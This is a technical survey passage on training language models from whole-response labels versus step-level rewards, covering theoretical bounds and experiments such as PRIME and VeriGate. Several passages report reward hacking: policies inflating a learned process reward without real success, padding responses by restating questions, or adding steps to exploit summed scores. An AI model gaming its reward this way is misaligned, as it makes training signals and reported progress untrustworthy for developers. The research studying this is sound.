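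The learner chooses its policy after fitting the rewards. If the fit overestimates an action that is rare in the data, the learner may choose a policy built around that action. The basic guarantee therefore requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. Jia and colleagues relax this requirement to good coverage of only the best policy by using *pessimism*, which means judging each policy by a reward model that fits the data but gives that policy a low score.

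### Why opposite errors do little harm

A fit can get a trajectory's total reward right but the individual steps wrong, for example by being 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next. A new policy might take the overestimated step and then continue differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

The central lemma limits this risk. Let f be the error in a trajectory's fitted total. Up to logarithmic factors, the lemma states that

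average of f² under the new policy ≤ constant × H³ × C × average of f² under the data policy.

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state depends on that state and not on how the agent reached it. If the data policy often visits a state s, the data therefore combine different routes into s with different routes out. Suppose half of the routes in have an error of +0.3 and half have −0.3, and the same is true of the routes out. The four combinations have total errors of 0.6, 0, 0 and −0.6. Their mean square is 0.18, which is the sum of 0.09 for the routes in and 0.09 for the routes out. Errors that vary between routes show up in the totals, so a least-squares fit would not have had such errors.

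When the totals fit well, all common routes into s must have nearly the same total error, Φ(s), and all common routes out must have a total error near −Φ(s). The same holds at the next state, s′, so the step from s to s′ has an error close to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is again potential shaping. These errors cancel along a new policy's trajectories just as they did in the data.

The argument fails at states where the errors vary between routes. The data policy must visit these states rarely, or the totals would fit badly, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. The proof applies this comparison one step at a time, so the factors of C add up over H steps instead of multiplying.

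### The price of a single noisy label

Ren and Xie allow noisy labels and determine more precisely how many extra trajectories are needed. In each round, their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), searches for step rewards and value estimates that rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the logged behaviour. It penalises rewards that fit the labels poorly and value estimates that are inconsistent between successive steps. OPAC then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. After the last round, it picks one of the policies from all rounds at random for each episode.

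When each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so that the total is between 0 and H, Ren and Xie prove that on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one, where C is the coverage of the best policy alone. They also prove that every algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories on some problems with a coverage of at most 2.

The hard problem is a row of H switches. The right setting of a switch earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one (1 − Δ)/2. The label is the unbiased two-valued one described earlier: H with probability total/H, and 0 otherwise. Correcting one switch raises the chance of the high label by only Δ/H, and detecting that difference takes about (H/Δ)² labels. A learner that gets a fixed share of the switches wrong loses about HΔ, so a loss of ε corresponds to Δ ≈ ε/H. Substituting this into (H/Δ)² gives about H⁴/ε² labels.

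In their Remark 2, Ren and Xie compare this bound with a known lower bound of order H³/ε² for learning from step rewards, and conclude that learning from a single label per trajectory takes H times as many trajectories. The two bounds come from different hard problems. On the row of switches, the factor is H², because a learner given a noisy 0 or 1 at each step, with the same averages, would need only about 1/Δ² = H²/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithms.

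The results also use different reward scales. The maximum total reward is 1 for Jia and colleagues and H for Ren and Xie, so an error of 5% of the maximum is 0.05 on the first scale and 0.05H on the second. Converting from one scale to the other changes the number of trajectories by a factor of H². The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| | Totals from 0 to 1 | Totals from 0 to H |
|---|---|---|
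| Enough with labels (Jia and colleagues) | H³C/ε² | H⁵C/ε² |
| Enough with labels (Ren and Xie) | H²C/ε² | H⁴C/ε² |
| Necessary with labels when C is at most 2 (Ren and Xie) | H²/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
| Necessary with step rewards | H/ε² | H³/ε² |

When both bounds are put on the same scale, the newer one is better by a factor of H. It uses a stronger version of the lemma, from later work by Yuan and colleagues, with a factor of H instead of H³.

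The upper and lower bounds match at H⁴ only when logarithmic factors are left out. One of these factors is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The row of switches has 2^H candidates, so this logarithm is about 0.7H, and the upper bound for that problem is closer to H⁵. The lower bound shows how the required number of trajectories grows with H, but it doesn't give a usable count. Its proof has a constant of 1/1024², so for H = 20 and ε = 1 it guarantees only that the learner needs more than 0.15 trajectories.

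These figures count trajectories, but a developer may care more about the number of scores. If H³/ε² trajectories are enough with step rewards, scoring all H steps of each one takes H⁴/ε² scores. Learning from labels takes H⁴/ε² trajectories with one score each. In this worst-case comparison, step rewards reduce the number of trajectories but not the number of scores.

### Comparisons between trajectories

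Both papers extend their results to preference feedback under the Bradley-Terry model. Jia and colleagues draw pairs of trajectories from a reference policy and pick the candidate reward function that makes the judges' choices most likely. The error bound depends on H and state-action coverage as before, but is multiplied by V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with the square of this factor. That square is about 55 for V = 1 and 12 billion for V = 5.

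The factor is so large because judges' choices barely change once the difference in total reward is large. The better trajectory wins 99.3% of comparisons when the totals differ by 5 and 99.8% when they differ by 6, so telling these cases apart takes many comparisons. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley-Terry model itself, not to their method of proof. They prove a bound of the same form for DPO when transitions are deterministic and no candidate policy moves too far from the reference policy.

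Ren and Xie's preference bound grows at least as fast as H⁶, although they describe it as preserving the H⁴C/ε² rate up to constants of the preference model. One of those constants multiplies the number of comparisons by 1 + 1/α, where α depends on H and on γ, the judge's sensitivity to differences in reward. For H = 20 and γ = 1, 1/α is about 970 million. A less sensitive judge makes 1/α smaller, but their formula for α implies that it is at least 4.5H² for any γ, which raises the H⁴ in the rate to at least H⁶. Some learners may need fewer comparisons than this bound.

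### Learning by exploring

An online learner chooses which trajectories to try, so there is no fixed data policy from which to compute a coverage ratio. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *coverability*, the best state-action coverage that any one data distribution could provide for all policies at once. Coverability is 2 for the switches, because coin flips cover every policy equally well.

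In each round, their algorithm chooses the reward and value functions that predict the highest total reward while fitting the labels so far. For each h from 1 to H, it then runs the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. With total rewards between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of H³/ε² trajectories, multiplied by the coverability and by a measure of the number of candidate functions. This is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with a reward at every step. A version for preferences has the same rate, apart from constants that depend on the judge.

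The offline method of fitting the rewards and then planning with them can fail here. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a wrong reward model keeps the learner away from the trajectories that would correct it, so it never improves. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and value functions together. For deterministic transitions, which include ordinary text generation, they give a simpler approach that needs no separate reward model and treats the label as the sum of the drops in value along the trajectory.

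They also construct a two-step problem whose rewards depend on a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. On the order of d²/ε² episodes are enough with a reward at each step, but with only the total reward as a label, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

The total of two step rewards can contain less information than the separate rewards. Suppose that as an action turns towards the hidden direction, one step's reward rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, except very close to that direction, where the total increases. A learner can then tell from the step rewards which way to turn, but the total is flat almost everywhere, and in many dimensions a random action almost never lands close enough to the hidden direction to increase it. Chen and colleagues prove that their problem is as hard as the ReLU bandit,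 a known problem with this kind of flat reward.

This does not contradict the polynomial bound, because with so many directions to try, the coverability must itself be exponential in d. Step rewards let the learner generalise from a few directions to all the others, but with only totals it has to search. Labels therefore require few extra trajectories only when coverability is low, even if the step rewards have a simple formula.

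### When every step must succeed

The bounds for offline learning assume that the trajectory reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. Ren and Xie show that this assumption matters by changing the objective for the switches to the all-success outcome, where the label is 1 only if every switch is right. State-action coverage is still 2, but a data policy that flips a coin for each switch gets a label of 1 only once in 2^H trajectories, or about once in a million for H = 20.

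Almost all the labels are therefore 0, and each 0 rules out just one of the 2^H combinations. Ren and Xie prove that, on the worst such problem, any learner's expected shortfall from the best policy is at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

With 20 switches and 1,000 trajectories, the shortfall is at least 0.2495, almost the same as with no data. Even with 262,144 trajectories it is at least 0.125. With a correct-or-incorrect reward for each switch, one trajectory would be enough, because the learner could keep the right settings and reverse the wrong ones.

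Rewriting the outcome as a sum of rewards, with −1 at the first failure, doesn't make Jia and colleagues' theorem apply, because the state would have to include the earlier settings. State-action coverage would then rise to 2^H.

Ren and Xie measure the loss of information with a coefficient κ. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of the squared difference in their step rewards to the squared difference in their predicted labels. For 20 switches with right-or-wrong rewards, κ is 1 if the label is the sum of the step rewards and about 10 million if it is their product. Their general upper bound on the number of trajectories is proportional to κ. A second coefficient measures how well differences in step rewards are preserved when an algorithm calculates earlier values from later ones. For objectives that allow this backward calculation, the bound is polynomial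 if both coefficients are moderate.

### What changes when the state is the whole prefix

For a language model, the state is the whole prefix, so each final state and token belong to only one trajectory. The coverage ratio at that step is the ratio for the complete response, so state-action coverage equals trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for DPO on tokens and suggest that their bounds are more useful in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

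In the switch example, an agent that remembers all its earlier settings can be in any of 2^19 states at the last switch, and the data policy reaches each state and chooses each setting there only once in 2^20 attempts on average. The argument about cancelling errors is also weaker, because it relied on combining different routes into one state. Responses 1 and 6 to the arithmetic prompt both arrive at 378 but by different working, so formally they are in different states, and the theorem gives no way to learn about one from what happens after the other.

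The theorem loses the exponential saving that made it surprising, but that does not prove that step rewards are better for language models. The standard guarantees for step rewards also rely on state-action coverage, which is now just as large. If the whole reward arrives with the last token, a reward at every step is a row of zeros followed by the label, so the two kinds of feedback contain the same information. Comparing them is meaningful only if the step rewards add information, such as a judgement of whether each step is correct.

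Trajectory coverage can still be manageable. Suppose the data policy answers a prompt correctly with probability q, and the target policy generates the same correct responses in the same proportions but no wrong ones. Each correct response becomes 1/q times as likely, so the trajectory coverage for that prompt is 1/q, whatever the length of the responses. This is 4 for the arithmetic prompt, where q is 0.25, and 10,000 for a prompt that the model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts. The ratio becomes very large only if correct answers are that rare or if the target policy uses only a particular wording. The all-success problem is an extreme case, with q = 2^−H. If each of its 20 settings were right 95% of the time instead of 50%, 36% of trajectories would get a label of 1.

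Trajectory coverage makes the lemma unnecessary. By definition, no trajectory is more than 1/q times as likely under the target policy as in the data, so the average squared error of a fitted label is at most 1/q times as large under the target policy as in the data. The number of trajectories needed to predict the target policy's average label depends on 1/q and on the number of candidate reward functions, but not directly on H. In RLVR, the policy being trained generates new data in every round, so 1/q falls as the policy's success rate rises.

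A weaker notion of coverage could restore part of the saving. Ren and Xie mention versions that compare the two policies only through functions the learner might use. If every such function treated "378, with 50 still to subtract" the same way however the model had reached it, the data for Responses 1 and 6 could count together. None of these papers proves that language models meet this condition.

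### Claims of an advantage for step labels

Two papers from 2026 claim a real gap in favour of process supervision, but both address a different problem from that of Jia and colleagues, who want to find a good policy.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyzes how many labels it takes to tell whether a particular step was good. It groups prefixes with the same meaning into one abstract state and assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference between abstract states. Testing step t of H then takes about 1/(Δ² × η^(H−t)) labels, where Δ² measures the step's effect on the abstract state right after it. With a million labels and Δ² = 0.1, the test works for steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η = 0.9, but only 32 if η = 0.7. Sampling many responses from the same starting point helps little if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1,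 any number of responses provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

The assumptions differ from those of Jia and colleagues in two ways. First, according to Emadi, their theorem does not apply to this setting because coverage grows exponentially with the horizon. Second, the lower bound is for tests that use only the labels. A learner that also uses the trajectories can identify which later states follow an early step, then estimate how often those states end in success from all the trajectories that pass through them.

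A step that is hard to judge in this model also matters little to the current policy. At the 110-step limit, by the formula, the step can change a success rate near 50% by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A better policy might benefit more from a good early step, so the lost information could still be useful. But an early mistake that makes success impossible is easy to detect from labels. Suppose every step must be right and the language model gets each one right 99% of the time. With 100 steps to go, a response without a mistake so far succeeds 37% of the time and one with a mistake never does, so about a dozen labels are enough to tell the two cases apart.

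Guo (2026) claims in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that training a verifier with labels on final answers requires about H/ln H times as many examples as training it with labels on every step, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is 6.7 times as many. The claim assumes that models can differ in their intermediate steps while giving the same distribution of final answers. Guo considers the result compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because that theorem allows gaps that are polynomial in H.

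The thesis derives the ratio from an upper bound on the error with step labels and a lower bound on the error with answer labels. As printed, both bounds are proportional to H/T, where H is the number of steps and T is the number of examples. They differ only in a logarithmic factor, which is ln(T/H) in one and ln T in the other. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the bounds differ by a factor of about 1.5, so the claimed ratio of 6.7 does not follow from them.

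Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where the average solution had 14.3 steps and the formula gives 5.4. This is better evidence that step labels reduce the number of examples needed, but each example needs a label for every step. Process supervision therefore used about three times as many individual labels (14.3 / 4.8) to reach the same accuracy.

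## Can credit for single steps be recovered from labels on whole responses?

Labels on finished responses don't determine how to divide the reward among the steps. But a language model can restart from any prefix, and a verifier can label the new endings. These extra labels show how much a step changed the chance of success, but not whether the step was correct, which human labellers judged in the first experiments.

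### Early experiments with human step labels

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on grade-school math with either final-answer labels or human labels on steps. Both approaches led to similar rates of wrong answers. Step labels, or a reward model that imitated them, helped the models avoid reaching right answers through bad reasoning. Reward models trained only on final-answer labels still agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels.

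*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on harder problems from MATH. It used reward models to choose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, without training the policy on the scores. The process reward model, trained on the step labels, chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final-answer labels.

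That outcome baseline is open to dispute because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately selected convincing wrong solutions for the process model but used ordinary samples for the outcome model. The outcome labels also counted solutions as correct when wrong reasoning led to the right answer. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with a large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still performed better, but outcome supervision improved noticeably when the labels for whole solutions came from the large model rather than a final-answer check, so false positives explain part of the original gap.

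Later researchers replaced the human labels with automatic ones and used the scores as training rewards. The first results were weak. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put the gain from automatic step scores at only 1–2% over outcome reward models.

### Sampling completions from a prefix

The usual automatic method is to stop a response after a step, sample many completions from there, and label each one. The share of completions that the verifier accepts is the estimated value of the prefix.

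Suppose a response to the arithmetic prompt begins "27 × 10 = 270", and 6 of 10 completions sampled from there end in 328. The prefix then has an estimated value of 0.6. The response continues with "27 × 4 = 98", and now only 1 of 10 completions ends in 328, because the policy rarely corrects the mistake. The estimated value has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, so the step has an estimated advantage of −0.5. The sampled completions show which step lowered the chance of a correct answer, which a single label for the whole response does not.

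Smaller effects take many more completions to detect. With ten completions per prefix, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so a drop of 0.5 stands out. A drop from 0.6 to 0.55 would need nearly 800 completions per prefix to reach two standard errors. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that such methods require about ten times as many samples for each step as ordinary training on whole responses. Developers therefore often train a process reward model to predict the values. Setlur and colleagues found that the data for such a model should come from many different responses with few completions each when the sampling budget is small, and from more completions per prefix when it is large.

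The value also depends on which policy writes the completions. A wrong step that this policy always corrects has an advantage of 0, and a correct step that makes the policy more likely to fail has a negative advantage. The verifier's mistakes also carry over into the value estimates.

### Why advantages are valid step rewards

Let μ be the policy that writes the completions, and V(s) its success rate from prefix s. The advantage of a step from s to s′ is V(s′) − V(s). Suppose the response above, which ends in a wrong answer, has value 0.25 at the prompt, 0.6 after the first step, 0.1 after the second and 0 at the end. The advantages are then +0.35, −0.5 and −0.1. They add up to −0.25, which is the label minus V(prompt). If the last step had instead reached the correct answer, 328, its advantage would have been +0.9 and the total 0.75, again the label minus V(prompt).

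All the intermediate values cancel, whoever wrote the response. If J(π) is the average label of policy π, then

average total advantage under π = J(π) − J(μ).

This is the *performance difference lemma*, which also holds when tool replies are random. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest average label. Jia and colleagues conclude that the advantage function of any policy μ, good or bad, is a valid step reward. This corresponds to potential shaping with μ's success rate as the potential.

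They also bound the effect of errors in the estimated advantages. If the estimates have a root-mean-square error of e, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most 2H√C × e, plus any optimisation error. Here C is the state-action coverage of the worst-covered policy. For 20 steps, C = 4 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is weak even with accurate estimates. For a language model, C is usually far larger.

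### Why success rates themselves can mislead

A simpler choice is to reward each step with its *Q-value*, the average total reward from that step onwards if μ chooses all later steps. When the only reward is a final label, the Q-value is μ's success rate after that step. Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this reward fails.

An agent first goes left or right, which earns no reward, and then chooses between two actions. On the left, the better action earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. On the right, the better action earns 2/3 and the worse one earns 1/2. The policy μ goes left and would take the worse action on either side, so under μ the Q-value of going left is 0 and the Q-value of going right is 1/2.

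| Path | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses 1/3. The sum counts the 1/2 available on the right twice, once when the agent arrives and again as part of the 2/3. The advantage of the second step subtracts the 1/2 already credited to the first step.

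In text, the same double counting can reward padding. Each time a model restates the question without changing its success rate of 0.6, it receives another 0.6 in reward, even though the advantage of the restatement is 0. When Setlur and colleagues trained on Q-values from strong policies, the resulting models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

Q-values and advantages rank next steps from the same prefix in the same order, because they differ by a constant there. But when a search uses Q-values to compare steps from different prefixes, a step that lowers a high success rate by 0.05 can rank above one that raises a low success rate by 0.20.

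### Choosing who completes the response

The theorem allows any μ, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*, but some choices are useless in practice. If the prover is the policy being trained, adding its advantages to the usual update only rescales the average update, because the policy gradient already contains them. A prover that always fails or always succeeds gives every step an advantage of 0.

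One adjustable prover is best-of-K, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does, so its success rate is pass@K. The table shows the advantage of two harmful steps under this prover, where q is the success rate of one attempt.

| Prover | Step that lowers q from 0.6 to 0.1 | Step that lowers q from 0.02 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Best of 4 | −0.63 | −0.04 |
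| Best of 32 | −0.03 | −0.20 |

More attempts magnify differences on hard problems and erase them on easy ones. Best-of-4 worked best for search in experiments with Gemma models on MATH.

Setlur and colleagues trained *process advantage verifiers* to predict the prover's advantages. Searching with these verifiers raised accuracy by more than 8% over using an outcome reward model to pick among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning with 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, adding the predicted advantages to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone. It also reached the same accuracy about six times faster, not counting the completions needed to train the verifier. The smaller model was the better prover for both policies, so a useful prover doesn't have to be stronger than the policy being trained.

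Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't fully cover this method. Each step's weight is the policy's own Q-value plus a constant α times the prover's advantage for that step alone. If the weight also included the prover's advantages for all later steps, the advantages would add up to the label minus V(s). That is the label with a baseline, so the average update would point in the same direction as with labels alone. Leaving out the later advantages gives the prover its influence, but it can also change which policy looks best. In the left-or-right problem, if α = 1 and the policy already acts perfectly on the second step, going left gets a weight of 1 + 0 = 1 and going right gets 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, so training favours going right, which is the worse choice. Accordingly, Setlur and colleagues' theorem guarantees improvement only if the prover's advantages don't conflict too much with the policy's.

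### Step scores without new completions

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, trains a second language model, π_φ, so that β log(π_φ/π_ref) for a complete response predicts the verifier label. The same expression for a single token is that token's reward, so PRIME does not need to sample completions from prefixes. DPO's implied reward has the same form, but PRIME learns it from labels instead of comparisons. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* introduced the idea in 2024 and found that additional training on Math-Shepherd's step labels, which come from sampled completions, did not improve results further.

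Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, PRIME ended with training rewards 6.9% higher than RLOO with labels alone. It matched RLOO's reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for RLOO, so PRIME matched RLOO in about half the time.

PRIME keeps updating π_φ on the policy's latest responses. When Cui and colleagues instead froze a reward model they had trained in advance, its accuracy at telling right responses from wrong ones started high but fell as the policy changed. The updated model's accuracy rose during training.

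It is less clear that PRIME works by finding the tokens that mattered. Cui and colleagues compared two ways to weight a token. The first subtracts the learned rewards of all earlier tokens from the label, using them as a value estimate. The second adds the learned rewards from that token onward to the label. The second did much better, which they interpret as evidence for process rewards over value models. But the two weights differ only by the sum of the learned rewards over the whole response, which is the same for every token in it. In both, the rewards of earlier tokens act as a baseline, so their effect cancels on average. The improvement in this comparison therefore comes from adding a learned score for the whole response to the label. That score can help by separating responses that have the same label, but it does not assign credit to steps.

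To score single steps, Mundada, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WS-GRPO*, train a small model to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, then use it to compare each prefix of a response with the same prefix plus one more sentence. The scores are meant to measure whether continuing was worthwhile. WS-GRPO averages them over the response, applies a penalty if the response has fewer than three or more than six steps, and adds a tenth of the result to the label. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage, so the method uses information about steps but doesn't give them separate credit.

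It mainly shortened responses. Across two Qwen models and four benchmarks, responses were shorter than the most concise baseline's in six of eight cases, but accuracy was 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points below the best baseline's in all eight. On science questions, one model's responses fell from 226 tokens to 16, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 87.9%. No baseline had only the length penalty, so we can't tell how much the prefix comparisons contributed. Oddly, the printed formula gives a high score when the model prefers the *shorter* prefix. If the code follows it, the formula itself favours stopping early.

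### Step scores only when every response fails

A learned step score is more detailed than a verifier label but easier to exploit. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) therefore uses a process reward model only when every response in a group gets a label of 0, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. After one pass of GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still had no correct response to 39.9% of MATH prompts.

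When the group has failed, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. It then subtracts the average of these sums over the group and divides by their standard deviation. In all other groups, it is ordinary GRPO. These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average scores over the six benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues report:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
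| Verifier labels, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Verifier labels, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every prompt | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all responses fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, on every prompt | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the step scores apply. With that restriction, a single product for the whole response does almost as well as VeriGate's separate credit for each step. VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 percentage points, and by 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12%. The 12% average includes a 50% gain on one benchmark, where the model solved three problems out of 30 instead of two.

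When Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy directly on the product of the step scores, the product rose quickly but the verifier reward stayed flat. This alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because they measured it on a subset of hard prompts where every method, including VeriGate, stayed near zero. Scores from a second process reward model strengthen the evidence. The directly optimised policy averaged 0.51 on the reward model it was trained against but only 0.03 on the second, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies had verified success rates below 2%. The collapse to 10.0% in the table also suggests exploitation, although the 7-billion-parameter model lost only about a point.

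Agrawal and colleagues argue that VeriGate resists exploitation because its advantages do not change when all the summed scores rise by the same amount. But a stylistic habit that adds 0.1 to every step's score raises the sum by 0.5 for a step with four steps after it and by only 0.1 for the last step. That difference remains in the advantages, and a policy can exploit it by writing more steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related objection from the developers of another method, PURE, who argue that summing imperfect step scores amplifies their errors and lets a policy exploit steps whose scores are too high.

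### One label for many tool calls

In agent tasks, each turn contains some reasoning and perhaps a tool call, and the final label usually applies to every turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that even an error and its later repair get the same credit.

Copying the label to every turn can also distort the average that GRPO subtracts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common version of GRPO that averages over turns instead of trajectories. Suppose one trajectory succeeds in two turns and another fails after eight. The average over trajectories is 0.5, and after GRPO subtracts it and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1. The average over turns is 0.2, and the advantages become +2 and −0.5.

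Several methods try to assign credit to individual turns. *TreeHCA* (2026) extends the rollout method by branching a trajectory at intermediate turns and crediting each turn according to how its continuations end. This requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is easy for a simulated shop but not for a live website. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit at the boundaries between tool calls, where the information available to the agent changes. *VETTA* (2026) learns one value for complete turns and another for the tokens inside them. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a formula that adds rewards for the current and later turns to the advantage from the final outcome.

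Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested whether such separation helps when it is based on what the verifier can detect. Their agents handled retail requests, such as exchanging an order, and a program checked the final state of the database. Success took five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups that leave the database unchanged. In 98% of trajectories, all the progress the verifier could detect came from a single turn, the final write.

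For each random seed, every version trained on the same trajectories with a single update, so only the credit differed. The table gives a continuous score for how well a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model met the requirements of new tasks.

| Credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| 0/1 label, all turns | 0.484 |
| Partial-credit label, all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial-credit label, turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
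| Partial-credit label, random turns | 0.513 |

Concentrating the credit on turns that made visible progress was no better than concentrating it on random turns, and both were worse than spreading it evenly. The average for random turns covers four seeds, and the other averages cover five. Concentrating the credit probably did worse because the final write depends on the lookups before it, which got no credit. The poor result for 0/1 labels comes from one update on a handful of seeds, so it doesn't show that they fail over a full training run.

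A second experiment, with a different model and benchmark, kept the total credit fixed and varied how many turns shared it. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over all turns. The drop was 1.7 points when the credit was spread over every turn whose effect the checker could detect, and there was no drop when it was spread over every tool call.

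These results are evidence against step rewards that miss necessary steps, a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. A lookup that raises the chance of success has a positive advantage even though it changes nothing in the database, so sampling completions could reveal that advantage. Zhou and colleagues also tried crediting lookups they knew to be useful, and again found no reliable benefit over crediting random ones. But those runs used only four seeds and did not test advantages estimated from completions.

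## Do labels on a model's own attempts teach more than correct solutions to copy?

A developer can spend a fixed budget on correct solutions for a model to copy, or on labels for responses the model writes itself. In their 2025 paper on test-time compute, Setlur and colleagues prove that labels can be worth more, even though a correct solution shows every token of a successful response and a label is one number about an attempt that may have failed.

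### Copying an expert or labelling attempts

Both learners start from the same base model. The imitator receives n correct responses from an expert, without labels. The other learner samples n responses from the base model and receives the bi-level reward of each, which is higher the sooner the response reaches the correct solution. It keeps every candidate reward function that fits these labels and picks the policy whose lowest score under those functions is highest.

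The comparison depends on two properties of the base model. *Heterogeneity* measures how much the reward varies between responses to the same prompt. For a prompt x,

σ²(x) = Σ average of Var[Q(s, a)],

where the sum runs over all steps, the variance is over the tokens a that the policy might write after prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert would average from then on. For the expert itself, σ² is simply the variance of its trajectory reward. Suppose H is 10 and the expert reaches the solution at token 2 half of the time, for a total of 9, and at token 10 otherwise, for a total of 1. Then σ is 4.

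*Anti-concentration* means that the base model has a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its own average:

c(x) = Pr[trajectory reward ≥ mean + σ√κ].

κ measures the expert's distance from the base model. It is the average of (π_e/π_b − 1)² over the base model's responses, where π_e and π_b are the probabilities the expert and the base model assign to a response. No policy at this distance can average more than mean + σ√κ, so c is the chance that a single response from the base model is at least as good as the best average the expert could have.

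With 0/1 labels, c can equal the success rate. The base model answers the arithmetic prompt correctly 25% of the time. An expert that writes only those correct responses, in the same proportions, has κ = 3. The threshold is then 0.25 + 0.433 × √3 = 1, so c is 0.25, the base model's success rate.

### Where the √H gap comes from

In the worst case, the imitator's average reward falls short of the expert's by at least the order of σ/√n, which is H/√n if σ grows in proportion to H. Suppose one possible expert takes a quick route to the solution in 50% of its responses and another in 51%. A sample of n responses determines that share only to within about 1/√n, and each response that takes the wrong route can lose up to H in reward.

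With labels, the shortfall is at most of order H/n, times 1/c and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. A candidate that fits n noiseless labels mislabels only about 1/n of the base model's responses, and each error lowers the reward by at most H.

If n grows in proportion to H, the imitator's shortfall grows like H/√H = √H, while the other learner's stays constant. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls for H = n = 10,000 are about 100 and 1. The largest possible total is 10,000, so the gap between the two learners is about 1% of the maximum, and that percentage shrinks as H grows.

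The lower bound for imitation relies on the bi-level reward. With a 0/1 label and an expert that is always right, every expert response earns 1, so σ is 0 and the bound disappears. Under the bi-level reward, the imitator therefore fails to learn which correct solutions are quick. The proof also uses the least helpful expert and reward possible, so the imitator can't assume that a shorter response is better. But a developer could count tokens and copy only the short solutions.

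The expert is the best policy within a fixed distance of the base model, so the theorem doesn't settle whether to copy a much stronger model. One hard prompt can also weaken the guarantee for labels, because c is the lowest value over all prompts. If the base model solves that prompt in only 0.1% of attempts and the expert does better on it, c is at most 0.001 and the bound is at least a thousand times larger than with c = 1.

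### Experiments on the gap

Setlur and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on their toy task, where a response must contain five tokens set by a hidden rule. They fine-tuned GPT2-xl on a mixture of hand-designed policies that find the five tokens at different speeds. For imitation, they sampled from this model until a response was correct, then trained on one correct response per prompt. For labels, they trained a second GPT2-xl to predict the bi-level total and used its predictions as the reward for REINFORCE. Finding where a response first succeeds takes about log₂ H verifier calls, so they used fewer prompts to keep the total at n calls.

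With n = 1,024, reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert until H became large, while imitation fell further behind as H grew. At a fixed budget of 64 tokens, extra data helped reinforcement learning more than imitation. But when the base model's responses varied little, imitation did better. The learned verifier had been trained on only a narrow range of responses, and it made more errors on the new policy's responses.

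The imitator in this test also needed a checker to discard wrong attempts. If the base model succeeds 25% of the time, getting one correct solution takes four labelled attempts on average. The experiment therefore compares learning only from successes with learning from both successes and failures, and the imitator used more labels.

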